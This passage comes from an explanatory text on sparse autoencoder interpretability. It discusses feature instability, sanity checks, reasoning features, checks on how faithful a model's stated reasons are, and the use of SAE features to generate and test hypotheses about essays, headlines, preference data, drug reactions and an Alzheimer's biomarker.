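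Larger SAEs can merge properties that a smaller SAE keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them. The larger SAE then has a feature for "blue square" but none for "blue".

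To look for features that are combinations of others, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The split is approximate, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

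The number of reasons listed for an essay score, and the value of each, depend partly on the size of the SAE. One SAE might assign 0.25 to a single feature for citations in a persuasive essay, while another might divide the same 0.25 between a feature for citations and a feature for persuasive writing.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that the instability is less fundamental than this suggests. It proposes that models build their representations from a fixed set of features and that SAEs recover the most common ones first. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, the overlap was at most 15% and usually zero. Some general features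 that disappeared at medium sizes came back in the largest SAEs.

These results may not apply to a model that writes ratings, because they come from two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They are also compatible with the earlier findings, because the proposed theory predicts that rarer features will differ between SAEs. For essay scores, a feature that appears in SAEs of several sizes is a better basis for an explanation than one found in a single large SAE.

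### Models with random weights

A feature can have a good description without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions of these features did about as well in fuzzing tests as those for the trained model. In the smallest models, the descriptions for the random versions did worse.

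A network with random weights can't grade an essay, but it still turns each occurrence of a word into related vectors, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

The random models' features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens across layers, while the trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network could plausibly produce a feature for the phrase "some people", but a feature for opposing views in many different wordings would be much harder to explain that way. The range of wordings that activate a feature is therefore more informative than its description score.

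The SAE can be randomised too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps parts of the SAE frozen at random values during training. In tests that used five features to detect a concept, these SAEs did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. So good detection doesn't show that an SAE has learned the right directions either. This criticism applies less to ablation results, because they measure how a direction affects the trained model's score.

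### Attempts at more stable autoencoders

One way to get more stable features is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method requires several training runs, but it shows that features can be made more stable with little loss in reconstruction accuracy.

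In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalize large weights when training SAEs. For Pythia 70M, the share of live features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features live in the SAE they used for steering, so the number of matching features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

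Stability is also different from correctness. If the sparsity penalty makes a citation feature miss newspaper citations, it may do so with every seed.

### Reasoning or the words that go with it

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features of reasoning itself in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. They chose ten words that appear much more often in the model's reasoning than in ordinary solutions, and ranked 65,536 SAE features by how active they were around those words. From the top 200, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

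They then steered the model with each of the 46 features at twice its highest normal activation. On 500 mathematics problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They chose the nine best features, and one that shortened the answers, for the main test. In that test, the largest gain on the same 500 problems was 2.2 points, or 11 problems, and one feature made the reasoning 20.5% longer.

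Some of that gain may come from selection, since the nine features had already done well on those problems. Longer reasoning may also help regardless of what the feature represents. Steering beyond a feature's normal range doesn't show how the model usually reasons.

Their comparison with the base model, which had no reasoning training, is harder to dismiss. They trained SAEs on both models with ordinary text and with written reasoning, and counted how many of the 46 features appeared.

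| Model | Ordinary text | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 4% |
| Reasoning model | 0% | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The lack of matching features in the base model is weak evidence that the features detect more than words like "perhaps". Features that only detected such words should have appeared when the base model read the same reasoning, but SAEs vary a lot, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a direction may have rotated during training. The features could also represent the reasoning model's tendency to write such words next, which the base model would have to a lesser degree.

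Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the vocabulary explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary text, they inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features, counting small effects and using each feature's strongest response across the different ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features responded strongly.

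A language model wrote two kinds of counterexample for 248 features that did not respond to inserted words: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

This test is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even features for simple properties miss some of the texts they should detect. It would help to know how many uncontroversial features, such as one for French text, pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also included the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but selected features by a different method, so their results don't directly test the 46 features. In that SAE, 77 of the top 100 features responded to inserted words on one dataset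 and 59 on the other.

The sparsity penalty should make SAEs favor vocabulary. Suppose a passage of reasoning contains a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", and content of the same total strength spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles. Each of those directions then has a strength of 0.1. As shown earlier, the penalty reduces every strength by λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the cue drops from 1 to 0.8, while all 100 parts of the content disappear because they are below the threshold of 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this for an idealized SAE. The model may therefore reason using many weak directions, leaving no single feature for an analyst to find.

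An SAE can learn a feature for the word "therefore" much more easily than one for a judgement such as "the argument is convincing", because a convincing argument can take many forms. An analyst can test which of the two a feature tracks by adding "therefore" to a weak essay and by paraphrasing a strong essay without it.

### Comparing features with the reasons a model writes

Researchers can also ask the model to explain its score in words. Comparing that explanation with the features is fair only if both come from the same prompt, because writing reasons first can change the score. A reason written after the score cannot have influenced it. When the model writes the reason first, the score depends partly on that text, even if the text leaves out most of what led to the score.

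An analyst can measure this dependence by removing the "some people" feature from the essay's tokens, once while keeping the original written reason and several times while letting the model write a new one. If the score drops by 0.05 with the original reason and by an average of 0.25 with new ones, most of the feature's effect passes through the written reason. An analysis of the rating prompt that holds the reason fixed would miss that part.

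If the model writes that an essay "considers the other side" and removing an opposing-view feature lowers the score, the stated reason matches the feature's effect. This is limited evidence that the reason reflects what influenced the score, because a model that merely summarised the essay would mention the objection too. Comparing many essays is more useful. Suppose the model's reasons mention the objection in 60 of 100 essays where the feature has a large effect, and in 58 of 100 essays that contain an objection but where the feature has no effect. The reasons then follow the essay's content, not what influenced the score. If the second count were 10 instead of 58, the reasons would be much more informative about what influenced the score.

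A written reason that disagrees with the features may still be true. Suppose the model praises an essay's balance, but the feature that raised its score responds to the phrase "some people". The model may also reward balance through features that the analyst missed. The analyst can test this by adding an objection to the essay without using the phrase. If the score doesn't rise, the written reason is probably false.

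When a feature affects the score but the model's stated reason doesn't mention it, the reason may just be incomplete, since two sentences can't list every influence. It is more serious if the model explicitly denies the influence, for example by writing that it ignored length when a length feature changes the score.

A planted cue gives a cleaner test because the analyst knows what changed. For example, an analyst could add a statement that the text was carefully revised, a claim that raised scores in the study by Xu and colleagues, and then read the AI judge's reasons for the higher score. If the reasons cover only content found in both versions, they omit the cause of the higher score. This test doesn't depend on the choice of SAE, so it can show that a written reason is incomplete even when no stable feature for the cue exists.

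## From a feature to a claim about the world

Suppose that, in tests on the invented essays, removing a feature described as "mentions an opposing view" lowers the model's scores, and edits to the text confirm the description. A teacher still couldn't use these results to advise students to mention opposing views to get better grades, because no human marker took part in the tests.

Getting from the feature to the advice takes three claims, each with its own test.

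| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature changes the model's score S | Remove the feature and recompute the score |
| The property in its description predicts the outcome Y | Label new essays for opposing views, then compare the human grades of essays with and without them |
| The property causes the outcome | Add or remove an opposing view and have markers grade both versions |

A feature can change the model's score even if the property it represents doesn't predict the outcome. For example, removing the invented feature for an opposing view might lower the score by 0.25, even though human markers give the same average, 3.4, to essays with and without an opposing view.

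A property can also predict the outcome without causing it. Perhaps stronger students mention opposing views more often, but markers give them better grades because they write more clearly. In that case, a weak student who added an opposing view would not get a better grade.

Failing one test doesn't rule out the later claims. In the earlier spelling example, mistakes affect the markers' grades but not the model's score. A property can also affect grades without predicting them. If teachers tell mainly struggling students to add an opposing view, those students' weaker writing could cancel out the benefit of adding it.

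### Searching for properties that predict an outcome

An analyst who cares only about the outcome can skip the model's score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with HypotheSAEs, a method that produces plain-language hypotheses such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

Movva and colleagues embed each whole text they want to study as a single vector of 1,536 numbers, then train a TopK SAE on these vectors. About a thousand features are enough, because the SAE has to cover only headlines or restaurant reviews, not language in general.

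A sparse regression then predicts the outcome from the features, with the penalty adjusted until the desired number of features remain. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts with high activations and ten with low ones, and describes a property that distinguishes the two groups. It does this three times, and the method keeps the description that best predicts the feature's activation on a sample of 200 texts.

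To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini labels whether each held-out text has each described property, and another regression checks whether the labels predict the outcome. This test doesn't use the SAE, so it evaluates the described property rather than the feature.

A predictive feature with a poor description can give a useless hypothesis. Let D(feature) be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature fires and texts where it is silent, and let D(description) be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

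D(description) ≥ D(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(description does not fit), P(feature silent))

The description "mentions an opposing view" fitted 10% of the essays, and the "some people" feature had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.75 for it, so δ = 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. If the pass rate differed by 0.20 depending on whether the feature fired, the formula would not guarantee any difference in pass rate between essays with and without opposing views. If precision and recall were both 0.95, δ would be about 0.06, and the same 0.20 difference would guarantee that the pass rates of essays with and without opposing views differed by at least 0.14.

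Movva and colleagues first tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They gave each Wikipedia article an outcome of 1 if it belonged to one of five common topics and 0 otherwise, then checked whether the method could recover the topics. It identified articles about episodes of *The Simpsons* almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.92. Other hypotheses were too narrow, such as New York State routes instead of roads in the northeastern United States, or too broad, such as historical battles instead of battles since 1800.

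The average F1 over the five topics was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for a standard topic model and 0.15 for each of two methods that rely more on language models. On bills from the US Congress, the advantage over the topic model was small, at 0.67 against 0.65.

The three real datasets were restaurant reviews with star ratings, speeches in Congress with the speaker's party, and pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. The method proposed 20 hypotheses for each dataset, and 15 of each 20 were significant in held-out texts after a correction for multiple testing. The total was 45 out of 60, compared with 24 for the best competing method. Some of the 45 are obvious, such as that reviewers who plan to return give more stars. Others add to earlier work. In a longer run on the speeches, 28 of 33 significant hypotheses still predicted the speaker's party after accounting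 for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study.

Like the earnings predictions from SAE-FiRE, these findings are about the data, not a model's reasoning. The features come from text embeddings, and the regression selects those that predict the outcome.

The headline data come closest to showing causes, because Upworthy showed each reader one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random. Differences in clicks beyond chance must therefore come from the headlines. But a headline that mentions shock may also mention a video, and nobody varied the two separately. The regression controls for the other 19 hypotheses, but not for properties that none of them covers.

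Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a similar method to study why people prefer one chatbot answer to another. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the differences, so each feature represents a way two answers can differ, such as in their use of emojis. Each SAE has only 32 features, with about four active per pair. They then use a regression to relate each feature to people's choices, controlling for the difference in length. Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices.

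The outcome here is a human choice, so the features describe preference data and not the reasoning of a reward model. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the features influence people's choices, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not they do. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers, answers that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often. Many of the refused requests were harmful. After Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a reward model trained on the votes improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on safety questions, where guessing gives 25%. This shows how those pairs affect a reward model, but not why users voted as they did.

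### Beliefs, memories and misread descriptions

Language models learn from human writing, including the prejudices in it. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) describes a feature for Black people that is also highly active on text about gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and incarceration. Strengthening this feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent. The feature's effect on the model's answer is no evidence about how Black patients behave, because the model may be repeating a stereotype from its training text.

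Comparing the predictions with hospital records might not expose the problem. If staff share the stereotype, they may be quicker to describe a Black patient as belligerent, and the feature would then predict what they write. An analyst would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the staff's impressions.

A model may also predict an outcome because it has already read about it. Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, gave Gemma 2 9B only drug names. They took each SAE feature's maximum activation over the name's tokens and used these values in a sparse logistic regression to predict whether the drug causes a particular reaction. The labels came from a reference set of 399 drug–reaction pairs, 165 with established evidence of a causal link and 234 without.

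| Reaction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.957 |
| Acute liver injury | 0.902 |
| Heart attack | 0.954 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.963 |

The regression probably achieves these high numbers by recovering published knowledge that Gemma learned in training. A drug's name reveals hardly anything about its effects, apart from endings such as "-statin" that identify its class. But the reference set dates from 2013 and draws on clinical trials, observational studies and case reports. Gemma's training text included scientific articles, so it probably covered many of these reactions.

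Testing on held-out drugs can't rule this out, because it excludes those drugs only from the regression's training data, not from Gemma's. Berkowitz and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how Gemma stores known facts, and the result is useful for that. For three of the four reactions, the features did better than asking Gemma directly, although the researchers put little work into the prompt. They also hope to find reactions that aren't yet known. A fair test of that would use reactions first documented after Gemma's training.

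SAE-FiRE may have the same weakness. Gemma 2 came out in 2024, a decade or more after the earnings calls, so its training text could include news reports of the results it was supposed to predict.

The description of a feature can mislead too. The drug study's model for kidney injury uses a feature described as "references to footwear or ankle attributes". Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that it reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation. A simpler explanation is that the description, which came from a public website, doesn't fit what the feature detects in drug names. On a brief reading, Berkowitz's team judged only 46.6% of the features to be even somewhat related to science.

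Even an accurate description of a feature can lead to the wrong conclusion. In one of the preference datasets, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so the annotators were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

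A result can also hold only for the people in the sample. LMArena users prefer an informal tone, while participants in PRISM, a study of conversations about values and controversial topics, dislike it. Jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit, but less likely in the preference data Anthropic collected. A regression on LMArena votes alone could pass every test on held-out LMArena votes and still poorly describe what people in general want from a chatbot.

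### A confounder in the invented essays

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the property and the outcome. Suppose the invented essays come from two courses of 100 students each. In the advanced course, 80 essays cite sources, and the pass rate is 90% with or without citations. In the basic course, 20 essays cite sources, and the pass rate is 50% either way.

| Invented essays | With citations | Passed | Without citations | Passed |
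|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced course | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Basic course | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Both courses | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

With the two courses combined, essays with citations pass 24 percentage points more often than essays without them. This gap is nearly four times its standard error, so new essays from the same courses would probably show it again. Citations predict passing in the combined data, but within each course, essays with and without citations pass equally often. The gap arises because advanced students cite more sources and pass more often.

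An analyst who knows the courses can compare essays within each course and average the differences, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. That isn't possible if nobody recorded the courses. It also fails if every advanced student cites sources, because there are then no advanced essays without citations to compare against.

The speeches in Congress probably contain a real example. In the HypotheSAEs results, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speaker. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the party in control handles more of the routine procedure, so the phrase probably reflects that role more than any Republican belief.

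*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to deal with confounders that the researcher can name. The researcher specifies them as covariates, which are recorded properties of each text's setting, such as the course. In the paper's example, language about national parks predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states.

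They change only the step that selects features. One version subtracts the group average from each text's feature activation and outcome. In the advanced course, where 80% of essays have citations and 90% pass, an essay with citations gets a feature value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a passing essay gets an outcome value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. After the same subtraction in the basic course, citations and passing are uncorrelated, so selecting the citation feature doesn't help the regression predict passing. This version also gives more weight to texts from rare groups, so that large groups don't dominate the selection.

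Subtracting averages works only if a property's effect has the same direction in every group. If citations raised the pass rate by 20 points in one course and lowered it by 20 in another of the same size, the two effects could cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues add the product of each feature and each covariate to the regression, so a feature can have a different weight in each group.

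They tested both methods on bills with known differences. When the differences of interest were rare, the subtraction method reached an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary regression. When the differences changed direction between two periods, the product method reached 0.58, compared with 0.36. But neither method beat the ordinary regression in the situation designed for the other, so the researcher needs some idea of which situation applies.

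In transcripts of maths lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how much they had to manage behaviour. The ordinary regression picked out language that enforces compliance. With the covariate, the method instead found teachers who had students explain concepts to each other in small groups. For this dataset and the speeches in Congress, four experts rated the hypotheses that only one of the two methods had found. The average helpfulness rating was 3.10 out of 5 with covariates and 2.50 without. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five hypotheses from each method.

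Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify which covariates matter, correct for missing ones or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim. If parents' income also affected citations and grades, conditioning on the course wouldn't remove income's influence within each course. Adding more covariates can also make the estimate worse. For example, adding a citation makes an essay longer, so if markers reward length, controlling for length would hide part of the citation's effect. The course is a more suitable covariate because students choose it before they write.

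Sometimes the text reveals a confounder. In the invented example, advanced vocabulary might reveal the course even if nobody had recorded it. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE features to adjust for such confounders. With simple yes/no confounders, it recovers simulated effects more accurately than the alternatives. This approach assumes that the features capture every relevant confounder, but an essay may contain no sign that its writer had a private tutor.

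### A possible signal of Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim of this kind comes from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting AI models. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a search inside Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that another company, Prima Mente, trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks attached to DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades predicts whether a person has Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in their blood. Its training data came from 81 people at Oxford University, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

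Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades and found that the model represents both a fragment's methylation and its length. To find out which of these the classifier relies on, the company trained an SAE on the same layer and ranked its features by gradient. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation but not to length.

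The next step didn't use the SAE. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 measures chosen in at least 90 of them. It then fitted a logistic regression to these 11 measures and tested it on 25 people from an independent group, alongside classifiers built from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

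| Measures used | AUC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire claims that fragment length generalises better than the other two signals. The estimates favour fragment length, but the intervals overlap widely, and 25 people are probably too few to settle the question. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is barely above chance.

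The classifier with all three kinds of measure had an AUC of only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire suggests this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a signal that came from how laboratories handled the Alzheimer's samples could also disappear in a different dataset.

Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect a confounder instead of the disease, and says larger tests are under way. No experiment has yet established a biological mechanism. The claim that fragment length predicts the disease is still a hypothesis, with some early support from new patients.

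A blood test that measures fragment length could help doctors detect Alzheimer's even if fragment length is only a consequence of the disease, just as a fever helps them detect an infection. But someone hoping to treat Alzheimer's by changing the fragments would need evidence that they contribute to the disease.

### The case for searching with SAEs

Despite these problems, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that discovery is what SAEs do best. In the studies where SAEs performed worse than simpler methods, such as the comparisons of probing and steering described earlier, researchers chose a concept in advance and tried to detect it or add it to the model's output. Plain probes and prompts work well for that, but they can't produce a list of concepts that nobody thought to look for.

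Peng and colleagues also explain why imperfect features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has given an analyst an idea for a concept, the analyst can label the data for that concept directly and no longer needs the activations. Suppose a feature for shocking headlines misses half of them. It would be a poor detector, but it could still give an analyst the idea that shock matters, and the analyst could use the labelled headlines to check whether that idea is wrong.

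This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but labelling the data catches only some mistakes, such as a description that doesn't predict the outcome. It can't reveal a confounder, because the labels for citations in the invented essays would show the same 24-point gap. It also can't recover a property that the SAE never learned, or that GPT-4o described too badly to pass the test.

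Peng and colleagues also developed HypotheSAEs, so part of their evidence comes from their own work. They acknowledge that SAEs may still be useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts more important. Discovering a flaw in a model can also be useful. An SAE might reveal, for instance, that a medical model relies on a property unrelated to the illness.

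Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses public SAEs in a similar way for economics. For example, researchers might give a random half of their participants some information about the economy and ask everyone for a written reaction. Carlson converts each reaction into about 10,000 yes/no values, one for each SAE feature, and compares the two groups on every feature, correcting for multiple testing. Because the SAE is already trained, a few hundred responses can be enough.

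Because participants were randomly assigned, the information caused any real difference between the groups' responses. This doesn't show what effect those responses would have on a reader. The description of each difference can still be wrong. Carlson finds that ready-made feature descriptions are usually poor on new kinds of text, so he has a language model write new ones from the participants' responses and tests them on held-out responses.

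### Checks from annotation to experiment

For a feature like "mentions an opposing view", it makes sense to do the cheap checks first.

1. Fix the description, then have people or a language model label new essays with it, without access to the activations, scores or grades. If two people often disagree about which essays mention an opposing view, the description is too vague to test.
2. Check whether the labels predict the human grades, also after accounting for simple properties such as length. None of the essays should have played a part in the search, even as copies. Upworthy used some headlines in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and the held-out data.
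3. Repeat the check with grades the model can't have read about, because they are unpublished or more recent than its training data.
4. Compare essays within the same course, and within any other group that could influence both the property and the grade. Look at the groups separately before averaging, in case the difference changes direction.
5. Try another school with different markers. A property that predicts grades in only one school may reflect that school's marking guide.
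6. Change the property in an experiment.

The experiment is the only check on the list that tests the causal claim directly. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) defines the ideal comparison as one between outcomes with and without the property, with the rest of the text unchanged. An existing essay provides only one side of this comparison, since it either mentions an opposing view or doesn't. Other students' essays are rarely similar enough to provide the other side. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) gives this as a reason ordinary causal questions are often poorly defined for text.

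The analyst can write the missing version instead. Suppose she takes 200 invented essays without an opposing view and makes two versions of each, one with an added sentence that raises an objection and one with an added sentence of the same length that supports the writer's position. She sends each version to a different marker, chosen at random, who doesn't know the purpose of the study. If the version with the objection gets 0.30 more points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0/√200 = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44, which is good evidence that the added objections raise grades.

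The objections should come in several wordings, as in the tests on the model. Even then, the result applies only to objections that someone else has added. A student who writes a clumsy objection may not gain anything. Because the outcome is the grade, the experiment can show only that these markers reward an opposing view, not that it makes the argument better.

To answer the causal question for depression, a study has to change something about the writer, as Onysk and Huys tried to do with the cheerful and hopeless diaries. Editing the text might change a doctor's rating of it, but it doesn't change the writer's illness.
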